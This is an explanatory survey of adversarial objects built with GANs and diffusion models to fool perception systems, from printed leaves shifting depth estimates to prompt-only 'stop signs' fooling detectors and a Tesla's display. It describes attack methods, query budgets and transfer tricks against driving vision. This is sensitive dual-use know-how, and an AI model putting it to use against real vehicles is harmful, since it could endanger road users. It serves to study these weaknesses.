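# Adversarial Objects Made by Generative Models and How Realistic They Look in Scenes

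## What is an adversarial object, and what do generative models change?

An adversarial object is a whole object, generated or altered, whose presence in a scene causes a recognition system to make mistakes. A passer-by sees a traffic cone, a logo or an oddly painted car, but a camera system processing the same view may miss a pedestrian, report a road sign that is not there, or misjudge the distance to a vehicle. Adversarial objects are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Early work in that field mostly changed the pixels of existing photographs by amounts too small to notice. Generative models produce new images from random numbers or a written description, so an attacker can use one to design the object itself.

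For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, generated a picture of a pile of fallen leaves to suit a road scene, printed it and placed it in view of a test vehicle's camera. MonoDepth2, a neural network that estimates distance from a single image, then placed another vehicle about 11% farther away than before. A printed traffic cone changed the estimate for a pedestrian by 42%. The largest average effect came from edited images rather than printed objects. Four generated objects in each scene raised the target's estimated distance by 46%, averaged over five depth models. An increase of that size would turn an estimate of 20 m into 29.2 m, which could delay braking, while the printed leaves would turn it into roughly 22 m.

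### What recognition systems output, and what counts as an error

The simplest target model (the recognition system under attack) is a classifier. It takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label. It is wrong when its label differs from the one a person would give.

A detector has to find objects as well as name them. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its output as a set of boxes, each with four numbers for position and size and one class label. Some detectors also attach an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object, and a confidence score for each class. Whoever runs the detector sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. The software also removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-confidence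 box where several boxes for one class overlap heavily.

Researchers grade the remaining boxes by comparing them with boxes from a reference set. They measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, that detection fails even if the label is right. A box that matches no real object is a false positive, and an object that no box matches is a false negative.

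Both counts depend on the thresholds. If an attack lowers a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.6 to 0.4, the detector misses the pedestrian at a confidence threshold of 0.5 but still detects them at 0.3. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

A depth estimator returns a number for every pixel, the estimated distance from the camera to whatever that pixel shows. There is no label to get wrong, so researchers measure a shift. Chen and colleagues use this ratio:

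ξ = Σ (f(z) − f(x)) / Σ f(x)

Here x is the original image, z is the image with the adversarial object in it, f is the depth estimator, and the sums run over the pixels of the target. A value of 0.46 means the model estimates the target to be 46% farther away than it did in the original image. The baseline f(x) is the model's own estimate rather than a measured distance, so the ratio measures how much the adversarial object changed the estimate, not how wrong the estimate became. If the model originally estimated the car to be too near, a small outward shift could make the estimate more accurate.

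A vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction, and returns text. It can misname an object, leave one out, invent one, or answer a question about the scene incorrectly. Grading this text is harder than grading boxes, because someone has to decide whether a loosely worded answer, such as "a vehicle" for an ambulance, counts as an error. Studies set their own rules for such cases, so their success rates depend partly on those rules.

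### Four kinds of attack

Attacks differ in what the attacker may change. The classic attack on a deep network adds a faint pattern to the whole image. The attacker looks for a pattern δ that causes an error while its size, measured by a norm ‖δ‖, stays within a limit ε. Under the L∞ norm, for instance, no pixel may change by more than ε. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the famous case of a panda photograph that a classifier labelled a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. Such attacks suit an attacker who can edit the image before the model receives it, but they are poorly suited to a street, where nobody controls every pixel.

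An adversarial patch limits the area an attacker may change instead of how much each pixel may change. Inside one region, typically a rectangle, the attacker may use any colours and can print the result as a sticker or a poster. However, strong patches often have high-contrast patterns that stand out from the object beneath them, as Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*.

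The attacker can also change the appearance of an entire existing object. Fang and colleagues trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs. The generator keeps the vehicle's shape and takes the new colours from the immediate surroundings or from something typical of the scene. An airplane, for example, is made to look like blue sky. The edits lowered detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy score, by more than 38% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

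Finally, the attacker can insert a new object into the scene. The new object does not have to touch the object it affects. In the leaves experiment, the leaves and the car whose estimated distance changed were in separate parts of the image.

In practice, these categories overlap. The leaves were physically a printed picture. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes a poster in the style of a road surface that causes 3D detectors to report an object that isn't there. The poster is shaped like a patch but looks like a piece of road. A workable test is whether a viewer would recognise a thing or only a pattern.

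One formula covers patches, repainted objects and inserted objects alike:

z = x(1 − M) + A M

Here x is the original image, z is the image that the target model receives, and A is the image of the adversarial content. M is a mask, a grid of the same height and width in which every entry is 0 or 1. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so each pixel of z comes from A where M is 1 and from x where M is 0. The region where M is 1 is a rectangle for a patch, the car's silhouette for a repainted car, and a stretch of previously empty road or pavement for an inserted object.

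The formula also affects how the object looks in the scene, because nothing outside the mask M changes. If M closely follows the outline of a traffic cone, the asphalt beside the cone stays as bright as it was, and the cone casts no shadow.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

The three main goals of an attack on a detector are to hide an object, to make the detector report one that does not exist, and to change an object's label while leaving its box in place. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) illustrates mislabelling with a stop sign that is labelled as an umbrella. Attacks on depth estimators add a fourth goal, which is to make an object seem nearer or farther than it is. An object that seems farther away may delay braking, and one that seems nearer may trigger it unnecessarily.

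Hiding an object is demanding because a detector considers many candidate boxes at different scales, and the attack must suppress all those that would still count as a detection. Creating an object takes only one box above the threshold. For a while this structure made detectors look fairly safe. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered signs from an earlier attack did not fool two standard detectors, and argued that attacking a detector differs greatly from attacking a classifier. But *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) presented a poster and stickers that made a detector ignore a real stop sign, and other stickers that made it report stop signs where there were none.

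The second half of a threat model is the attacker's access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none. In practice, a white-box attacker can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the image would raise or lower the model's scores, and use them to choose changes. A black-box attacker can only send images and look at the results. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradients from many queries. If it returns only labels, the search is slower, though NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against classifiers. Partial knowledge, such as the architecture without its parameters, is called gray-box access.

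An attacker who cannot query the target model has to rely on transfer, where an attack optimised against one model also succeeds on another. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common way to make transfer more likely, which is to optimise the attack against several substitute models together.

NIST defends white-box results because they describe a worst case, but they are weaker evidence of what attackers actually do. NIST's own list of real-world evasion attacks covers face recognition, phishing pages and malware, but includes no generated roadside objects. In one study of a commercial phishing detector, 100 of 4,600 uncertain samples were adversarial, and the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

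### What a generator changes

The norm limit in the classic attack also keeps the image's true label the same, because the image barely changes. A researcher can therefore count errors without asking people what the image shows. When an attacker generates a new object, its true label is no longer guaranteed. A classifier's failure to recognise a generated "stop sign" does not count as an error if people cannot recognise it as a stop sign either.

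Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined this broader class of attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let o(x) be the label a person would give a realistic image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image with o(x) ≠ f(x), whether or not it resembles an existing photograph. To find such images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network turns random numbers into images while a discriminator network learns to tell those images from real ones. Once the generator is trained, the attacker searches over its input numbers rather than editing pixels. Every candidate is therefore an image the generator can produce, which for a good generator means a plausible one.

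The search was designed to push the classifier towards a wrong label, stay near a random starting point so that the results would vary, and keep a separate classifier in agreement with the intended label. Five crowd workers then judged each image by majority vote.

One defence for classifiers of handwritten digits came with a mathematical certificate that no attack within a norm limit of 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated only digits that the defended classifier got wrong, and people recognised 88.8% of them as the intended digit. The researchers noted that this does not break the defence, because its certificate covers only small changes. Without a norm limit, the generator did not always produce the intended digit, and people accepted only 57% of the images meant to show a 1.

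*Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) applied the idea to detectors instead of classifiers. It took an existing GAN for company logos and, without further training, adjusted the GAN's input numbers until a traffic-sign detector falsely detected a sign in the logo's place. A penalty kept those numbers close to the GAN's training distribution, because inputs outside it produce unnatural-looking logos. Logos suit this attack because they already appear on cars, shops and billboards. The attack needed white-box access to one detector, but the resulting logos also worked against others.

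*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes two groups that applied the same search to patches in 2021. Hu and colleagues searched the inputs of a GAN for patches that looked natural and lowered a detector's scores. Doan and colleagues used a GAN trained on photographs of flowers and obtained patches that look like flowers. Each generator can produce only the kind of image it was trained on, so a GAN trained on logos gives an attacker only logos.

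### How diffusion models work

Diffusion models removed much of that restriction. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe two processes that run in opposite directions. One starts from a training image and adds random noise until nothing of the image remains. The other starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image appears. The noising needs no learning, only arithmetic:

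z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here z_0 is the clean image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 parts image and 0.6 parts noise. During training, a network learns to predict ε from z_t. Subtracting the predicted noise from z_t and rescaling gives a rough estimate of the clean image, which an attacker can pass to the target model long before the picture is finished.

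The predicted noise also yields the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The score is the gradient of log p(z_t), where p(z_t) is the probability density of noisy images at step t. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) gives the score as the predicted noise divided by √(1 − ᾱ_t), with the sign reversed because noise leads away from plausible images. Denoising follows the score step by step, and some versions add a little fresh noise along the way. An attacker can add a term, called guidance, to steer each step towards a chosen error.

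Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, works on compressed versions called latents. An encoder turns the image into a latent, the noising and denoising take place on that latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In such models, z_0 and z_t stand for latents, not for the composite image z. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which the noise predictor uses at every denoising step, so the same starting noise leads to different pictures for "a pile of fallen leaves" and "a traffic cone".

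Inpainting puts a generated object into an existing photograph. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) describes the procedure for driving scenes. The user marks a region with a mask and writes a prompt, such as one for a silver sedan in the nearest lane. The model regenerates only the marked region, and a final step composites it with the original image. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) shows that the starting noise and the unmasked surroundings also influence the result and can override what the user wants. If someone erases an object but leaves its shadow, the model may draw the object again to match the shadow.

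The surroundings thus affect what appears inside the mask, whereas a GAN that generates a logo in isolation has no information about the wall where the logo will hang.

### From diffusion patches to inserted objects

The first attacks of this type on detectors were still patches. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), Lin, Chu and colleagues generated a picture from a text description and pasted it onto photographs of people. They then repeatedly added noise to the patch up to the halfway level, denoised it with the same text, measured how confidently a detector still found the person, and adjusted the patch to lower that confidence. The repeated denoising kept the picture natural. Lin and colleagues claim that their patches look better than those from earlier methods, and they call the attack performance "acceptable". *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*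 (2023) makes a similar claim and calls its attack "competitive", so the gain in 2023 was in appearance rather than strength.

In 2025, adversarial content could be an object inserted into the scene instead of a picture on a shirt. Chen and colleagues could place an object in almost any region beside the target and adapt its appearance to the surroundings. This realism still seems to have weakened the attack. A single generated object shifted estimated depth by 14% on average across the five models, compared with 18% for an earlier patch attack, and the generated objects had a clearly larger effect only when a scene contained several. More recent work edits whole scenes. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) attacks models that build road maps from a car's cameras, and runs only 6 of 20 denoising steps to preserve much of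 the original scene.

### Two meanings of "open-vocabulary"

Both the attacker's generator and the model under attack can now take text prompts, and both are described as "open-vocabulary". An open-vocabulary generator can draw whatever a prompt names. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they used a vision-language model to propose a plausible object for the chosen spot based on each scene, and the diffusion model then drew that object.

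An open-vocabulary detector can look for any object named in a prompt. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) explains that early detectors had a fixed list of classes and had to be retrained to add one. Newer detectors, such as Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, accept words instead. SAM 3, a segmentation model, also takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask and a confidence score for every matching object in the image, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) uses the term "open-ended detection" for a further variant in which the model produces the candidate categories itself.

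Neither ability implies the other. Lin and colleagues used a text-driven generator against detectors with 80 fixed classes, and the depth estimators in the leaves experiment have no vocabulary. When the target does accept words, its errors depend partly on which words it is given. If a detector is given only "car" and "pedestrian", failing to report a traffic cone is not an error, but reporting the cone as a pedestrian is. With SAM 3, each extra phrase is a separate query and takes more computing time, so an operator has a reason to keep the list short.

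## Can a text prompt alone produce an object that fools a detector?

Most attacks that use a generator also need the target model, because the attacker adjusts the image repeatedly until the model makes a mistake. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (posted in 2023 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024) describes the Natural Denoising Diffusion attack, which skips that step. Sato, Yue and colleagues gave ordinary text-to-image models prompts that kept the words "stop sign" but asked for the wrong shape, colour, text or pattern, and then ran detectors on the results. The detectors still reported stop signs in many of the pictures, while few of the people shown a sample agreed.

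An attacker who works this way needs only a few seconds with a public image generator, without any gradients or queries. Creating a false detection is also one of the easier goals for an attack.

### The prompts and the detection rates

Earlier research on human vision found that people recognise objects mainly by shape, texture and colour. Sato and colleagues split texture into text and pattern, because lettering matters so much on a sign, and wrote a prompt template for each of the four features. Their examples are a square stop sign, a blue one, one with "hello" on it and one with a checkerboard pattern. Keeping or altering each feature gives 16 combinations. They generated 50 images per combination with each of three diffusion models: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF.

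They did the same for fire hydrants and horses, leaving out the text feature. They picked these three classes because detectors found them more often than other classes in early trials, so the rates are probably higher than for a typical object. The dataset later grew to 45,820 images, covering 15 classes and seven generators.

Sato and colleagues then ran five detectors on the images: YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, DETR and RTMDet. All five were trained on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with 80 object classes. The confidence threshold was 0.5, and an image counted as detected if the detector reported at least one stop sign in it. The table gives the average over the five detectors, by altered feature.

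| Generator | None (plain prompt) | Shape | Colour | Text | Pattern | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 95% | 86% | 87% | 82% | 51% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 74% | 37% | 67% | 68% | 68% | 28% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 98% | 66% | 88% | 88% | 82% | 32% |

With one feature altered, the detectors still reported a stop sign in more than half of the images in every case but one. The last column, where all four features are altered, is a harder test, and its averages combine very different results. YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in 60% of DeepFloyd IF's fully altered images, while YOLOv5 reported none. YOLOv5 also reported none in DALL-E 2's fully altered images and found one in only 6% of Stable Diffusion 2's. Sato and colleagues call the attack "model-agnostic", which seems fair when one feature changes but too strong when all four do. In a supplementary test, the newer YOLOv8 was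 generally easier to fool than YOLOv5.

Results for the other two classes were inconsistent. With every feature altered, the detectors still found a fire hydrant in 47% of DeepFloyd IF's images but in only 3% or 4% of those from the other two generators. For horses, Stable Diffusion 2 had the highest detection rate, at 53%. Asking for a horse of the wrong shape raised the detection rate above that of the plain prompt for all three generators. Changing a word in the prompt evidently does not always remove something the detectors use.

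Image classifiers appeared even more vulnerable than detectors, labelling between 47% and 78% of the fully altered stop signs as stop signs, depending on the generator. But this comparison makes the attack look more effective than it is. Unlike a detector, which can report no object, a classifier must choose a label from its list. The stop sign is COCO's only road sign, so a blue square sign has no better label available.

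Sato and colleagues also tested BigSleep, an older system that uses text to steer a GAN, and measured a detection rate of 7.5%. They concluded that diffusion models had made the problem much worse. That holds for two of the three diffusion models, but DALL-E 2's rate of 6% in the last column is no higher than BigSleep's.

### What people said they saw

To find out whether the detectors were wrong, Sato and colleagues recruited 82 English speakers in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Participants saw three images per prompt, from DeepFloyd IF and BigSleep only, and were asked whether the object was in the picture. For DeepFloyd IF's plain "stop sign" images, 56% said yes. The share fell to 25% when the prompt altered the sign's pattern, 19% for shape, 11% for colour, 7% for text and 8% for all four.

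In the study's headline result, which covers signs with only their text altered, detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of the images and 93% of people saw none. When all four features were altered, people were about as unlikely to see a stop sign, but detectors reported one in 32% of the images.

The two figures also describe different sets of images. The 88% covers all 50 images for that prompt, while the 93% covers only three, which Sato and colleagues chose from images that had already fooled at least one detector. This selection hardly matters for altered text, since Faster R-CNN alone reported a sign in 96% of the images. It matters more for the fully altered signs, where up to 40% of the images may have fooled no detector.

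A bigger worry is the baseline, because only 65% of participants said yes to photographs of real stop signs. Something other than a missing sign led some people to answer no, and it may have been the question's wording. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the original question as "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?", and Sato and colleagues list the questionnaire under the title "AI Images' Realism Survey". Someone who recognised a stop sign but suspected that a computer had drawn it could honestly have answered no. It is safer to compare prompts for the same generator. Changing the prompt cut the share who said yes from 56% to 7%, and the question's wording alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

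### Does a blue square stop sign have a correct label?

If a generator is prompted for a blue square stop sign and the detector reports the result as a stop sign, that may not be a mistake. Real stop signs fade, rust and collect stickers, and a detector that missed every odd-looking one would be dangerous. On this view, the high detection rates are evidence of good generalisation.

Generators do not always follow prompts, so the objection is wrong to assume that the prompt determines what the picture shows. Sato and colleagues note that a model might draw an ordinary stop sign despite the instruction. It could also draw a blue panel that nobody would take for a sign. Traffic law has a stricter rule, which counts only a red octagon with the right lettering as a stop sign. But under that rule, a detector would be "wrong" to label a repainted sign a stop sign even if every driver stopped for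 it, and it would be odd to call that an attack.

On a road, it matters whether the software and a human driver would take the same object for different things. By the standard of Song, Kushman and colleagues, the stop-sign attack succeeds on an image only if the model's label f(x) is "stop sign" and the human label o(x) is not. Researchers can't determine o(x) from the prompt or from another model's output, so they have to ask enough people. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for studies of this kind, estimated the sample size before collecting 50 annotations for each diffusion-based attack it tested.

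Sato and colleagues concede that they have not confirmed the stealth of their whole dataset, because having people annotate every image would have cost too much. They report no human judgements alongside the detection rates for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, so some of those detections may well have been correct.

Ma and colleagues later asked 121 people whether they saw a real stop sign in prompt-only images, separating images that contained the readable word "STOP" from those that did not. With the word, 68% of people saw a real stop sign, and without it 26% did, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Eight detectors showed the same pattern, with an average detection rate of 45.8% with the word and 15.3% without it. The images that "fool" detectors most often are therefore also the ones that people tend to accept as stop signs, and for many of those images, the objection that the detector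 was not fooled is right.

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to draw animals that a classifier would mislabel. The classifier mislabelled 4.1% of images made from plain requests for an animal. Adding random words for details such as colour, weather and posture raised that to 36.5%, and searching for the words that caused the most errors raised it to 84.7%.

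A search like this can succeed by producing pictures with hardly any animal in them. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues rewarded prompts whose images still matched the animal's name, according to a separate model that compares images with text. Ten volunteers rated how much of the intended animal the pictures contained, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the reward and 3.3 without it. Without the reward, many of the classifier's apparent errors would not have been real errors, because the pictures showed so little of the animal.

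### The Tesla test

Sato and colleagues also printed 11 images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windshield cameras of a Tesla Model 3. Eight of the 11 made a stop sign appear on the driver's display. The researchers had picked images with high confidence scores on public detectors, especially YOLOv5, but had not optimised them against Tesla's software. The attack still transferred to a commercial product, at almost no cost.

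Two of the eight successes came from Google Duet with the plain prompt "stop sign", which contained no instruction to change any feature. Sato and colleagues judged that these pictures do not look like stop signs. Without those two, the result is six out of nine.

The link to the user study is also weaker than it looks, because none of the eight prints that fooled the car was among the images people had judged. The only diffusion images participants judged came from DeepFloyd IF, and the one DeepFloyd IF print failed. Sato and colleagues add that the prints did not work reliably at different distances, and that the weakness may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. They recorded only what the car's display showed, so the test does not establish whether the car would have braked.

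### Retests with newer detectors and generators

The attack was less successful when another group tested it. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted the released stop-sign images at random places into six street scenes and ran YOLOv5, RT-DETR and YOLOv10 at the same threshold of 0.5. Averaged over the three detectors, images with altered text were detected as stop signs in 40% to 50% of cases, and images with all four features altered in only 5% to 10%. YOLOv10, the newest of the three, was the hardest to fool, at 23% to 33% for altered text and 1% to 5% for all four features. Raising the threshold to 0.8 in one scene cut the altered-text average from 44% to 29%. Xing and colleagues stress that success depends heavily on the scene and on the image's position in it.

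Ma and colleagues also used composites to measure the 15.3% rate for images without "STOP". They shrank and rotated the images at random and placed them on 1,000 photographic backgrounds. The rate ranged from 1.6% for YOLOv4 to 44.4% for Mask R-CNN, and was 11.9% for YOLOv11, a 2024 detector. In a driving simulator, the prompt-only images did not make the car stop in any of ten runs.

Ma and colleagues had a reason to prefer a weak baseline, since they were introducing a stronger, optimised attack, DiffSign. But two of them had worked on the original study and had little to gain from making it look weak. Their prompts also differed from the original ones, which may explain part of the gap between the original 88% and their 15.3%. Still, both retests suggest that a detector is much more likely to mistake a picture for a stop sign when the picture fills the frame than when it appears at a realistic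 size in a street.

Both retests used newer detectors but not newer generators. Xing and colleagues reused the original images, and Ma and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an update. It repeated Zhu and colleagues' search with Z-Image, a generator from 2025. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, was only 38% accurate on the resulting animal pictures. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, did better. So newer generators can still produce pictures that a classifier misidentifies, at least when a search picks the words. It is still unknown whether they turn "blue square stop sign" into something that a current detector reports as a stop sign.

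### Why might the detectors still report a stop sign?

Sato and colleagues explain their results with an idea from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). A model learns whatever features help it predict labels on ordinary images. Sato and colleagues call the features people rely on, such as a stop sign's red colour and octagonal shape, robust. Non-robust features also help predict the label, but people can't make sense of them. An example would be a faint texture that happens to accompany stop signs in photographs, which a model would learn to use because it raises accuracy.

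The hypothesis is that diffusion models have also learned these features and draw them whenever the prompt contains "stop sign". The altered prompt would then remove the features people look for and leave the others in place.

To test this, Sato and colleagues trained two classifiers of the same design, one on ordinary COCO images and the other on "robustified" copies, which are meant to keep the robust features and suppress the others. If the attack depends on non-robust features, the robustified classifier should label fewer of the fully altered images as stop signs. On average it did, labelling 61% of them as stop signs, compared with 78% for the ordinary classifier. Both classifiers labelled 93% of the plain images as stop signs.

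The averages support the hypothesis more strongly than the results for each generator do. Most of the gap between the two classifiers comes from DALL-E 2, where they scored 70% and 34%, and whose fully altered images fooled the detectors least. For DeepFloyd IF, whose images fooled the detectors most, the scores were 98% and 92%. Since a classifier trained to do without non-robust features still labelled 92% of those images as stop signs, something else must account for most of the effect there. It could be something quite visible, such as a flat panel on a post beside a road.

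The results for the other two classes are inconclusive. For fire hydrants, the pattern reverses. DeepFloyd IF shows a large gap between the two classifiers (90% against 20%), while for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 both classifiers lost about the same amount of accuracy. For horses, the robustified classifier never learned to recognise even the plain images.

Sato and colleagues also looked for a link between how well a generator spells and how often its images are detected. They asked each generator to write single words and checked the results with text-recognition software. DeepFloyd IF spelled best, followed by DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and BigSleep, the same order as their overall detection rates. However, four generators are a small sample, and the order does not hold for fully altered signs, where Stable Diffusion 2 has a much higher detection rate than DALL-E 2.

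A simpler explanation would be that the generators and detectors had trained on the same photographs. To check, Sato and colleagues split three small image datasets in half and trained small diffusion models and classifiers on the halves. Classifiers did about equally well on generated images whether or not the generator had trained on the same half, which counts against the idea that both had memorised the same pictures. Both could still have learned the same habits of photography, because two random halves of one dataset share them. The test also did not remove any features. The researchers write that their evidence is not sufficient to establish the root cause.

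The animal attacks add to the doubt. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand tiny changes to an image, which should make it rely less on non-robust features. Yet when Zhu and colleagues tested two adversarially trained classifiers on pictures built to fool an ordinary one, the two mislabelled 88% and 91% of the pictures. Jia and colleagues found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP often did worse than standard CLIP on naturally difficult images. These results are only loosely comparable to the stop-sign results, because the animal pictures make a model miss something that is there, while the stop-sign prompts make it detect something that isn't.

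## Which generated objects do open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models get wrong?

The stop-sign prompts made detectors report an object that most people did not see. An attacker may instead want a detector to miss an object in plain view. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) looked for such misses in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* They put thousands of generated objects into real photographs and counted the misses by detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names. They never adjusted an object to fool a detector, so any pattern in the misses is a blind spot they found by sampling.

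### Putting unusual objects on the road

The researchers built two inpainting pipelines. One starts from LostAndFound, a set of street photographs with small obstacles on the road, such as toys. They kept the 179 images that had exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels (about 55 by 55). For each object to be generated, they drew up to four random words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and joined them into a prompt ending in "hybrid". A model based on Stable Diffusion then painted the object into an oval mask over the original obstacle. Generating 20 objects for each scene produced 3,580 images.

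For the other pipeline, they asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street. It listed mostly animals and household items, including a penguin, a sofa and a vacuum cleaner. The inpainting model then replaced an object already on the road with one of these, mainly in front-camera images from the driving dataset NuImages.

Inpainting sometimes produced no object or only erased the old one. The researchers checked the images by hand and discarded these failures, since an empty stretch of road would otherwise count as a missed detection. That left 3,539 hybrid images and 4,102 NuImages scenes. An object blended from four random words has no correct name, but this hardly matters if the detector only has to find "object".

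They tested four open-vocabulary detectors (Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, MDETR and OmDet-Turbo) and, for comparison, Faster R-CNN, an older design with a fixed list of classes. They ran each open-vocabulary detector separately with five prompts: "object", "object . animal . person", "object on the street", "obstacle on the street" and "something on the street". An object counted as missed only if the detector had no matching box above a low confidence threshold of 0.1.

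### Why the scores for real and generated objects disagree

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14%) and 582 of the 3,539 hybrids (16%). Its area under the precision-recall curve was also nearly the same for real objects (0.652) and generated ones (0.659), but its average precision fell from 0.549 to 0.198.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off, with 1 as a perfect score. For both the area and the miss counts, a box was correct if its IoU with the reference box exceeded 0.5. Average precision here is stricter because it averages the same calculation over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. So Grounding DINO's boxes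 for the generated objects often overlapped the reference boxes enough to pass at 0.5 but not at the higher thresholds.

The reference boxes may be the cause, because each one was drawn around the original obstacle and the new object may not fill it. Suppose the generated object is 80% as wide and tall as the box, and the detector outlines it perfectly. The IoU is 0.64, which passes only three of the ten thresholds. If the object is 70% as wide and tall, the IoU is 0.49, and a perfect detection counts as a miss even at the lowest threshold.

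Mütze and colleagues suggest that a lack of photorealism caused the fall, but the results in their appendix better support the explanation based on inexact boxes. When they lowered the IoU threshold to 0.1, the area for hybrids rose from 0.659 to 0.806, while the area for real objects rose only from 0.652 to 0.679. A threshold this low accepts some inaccurate boxes for both hybrids and real objects. Grounding DINO therefore probably found some of the 582 objects counted as missed. At the lower threshold, it detected the generated objects more easily than the real ones, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the two are about equally challenging. The NuImages scenes were easier still, with an area of 0.907.

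Researchers ran a few small control tests, all with the prompt "object on the street", to check whether Grounding DINO was reacting to the editing instead of the objects. It detected 175 of 179 plain white ovals pasted over the obstacles and 162 of 179 grey ones, so a blank shape that differs in colour from the road is evidently enough to trigger a detection. It detected only 1 of 16 sharp-edged pieces of road surface copied over the obstacles, and nothing in 21 images where inpainting had replaced the obstacle with road, so neither sharp edges nor traces of inpainting were enough by themselves.

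### Location matters more than the kind of object

Most scenes had no misses, but in a few the detector missed almost everything. If the misses had fallen at random at a rate of 16%, about 97% of scenes would have had at least one miss among their 20 objects.

Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the hybrid dataset with slightly different inpainting settings and counted the misses in each scene. The counts correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between versions, although the objects were different each time. Their correlations with the counts from the real dataset were lower, between 0.44 and 0.61. Part of that gap is expected, because a scene with one real object can have only zero misses or one.

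Every version put the new object in the same place, so either the scene or the place could have caused the misses. To separate the two, the researchers chose some easy and some hard scenes and painted random objects at 2,000 positions on the road in each. The easy scenes had areas where Grounding DINO often missed objects, and the hard scenes had areas where it found nearly all of them. When the researchers painted only robots into a NuImages scene, the misses still clustered in certain areas.

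Together these tests are good evidence that location affects detection more than the kind of object does. Results tended to be the same for different objects in one place, but not for one kind of object in different places. However, the prompts never named a kind of object, so the detector did not have to recognise the kind. It might matter more with a prompt such as "penguin". Some of the effect of location could also come from inpainting, which adapts an object to its surroundings, so a robot in shadow may look quite different from one in sunlight.

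The blind spots also moved from scene to scene and changed with the detector and the prompt. YOLO-World missed objects across most of the road, while Grounding DINO had a few distinct weak areas. An attacker could not find one blind spot and reuse it everywhere, so some attacks measure the target model's sensitivity before placing an object.

### The wording of the detection prompt

The detectors' miss rates varied widely across the five prompts, even though the prompts mean nearly the same thing to a person looking for an obstacle. Each cell below gives the share of real objects missed, then the share of hybrids missed, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

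| Prompt | Grounding DINO | OmDet-Turbo | MDETR | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 14% / 16% | 15% / 25% | 21% / 38% | 88% / 89% |
| "object . animal . person" | 7% / 16% | 8% / 20% | 11% / 37% | 53% / 72% |
| "object on the street" | 9% / 26% | 30% / 26% | 10% / 31% | 26% / 49% |
| "obstacle on the street" | 34% / 38% | 14% / 36% | 42% / 40% | 95% / 99% |
| "something on the street" | 44% / 54% | 78% / 82% | 33% / 43% | 78% / 91% |

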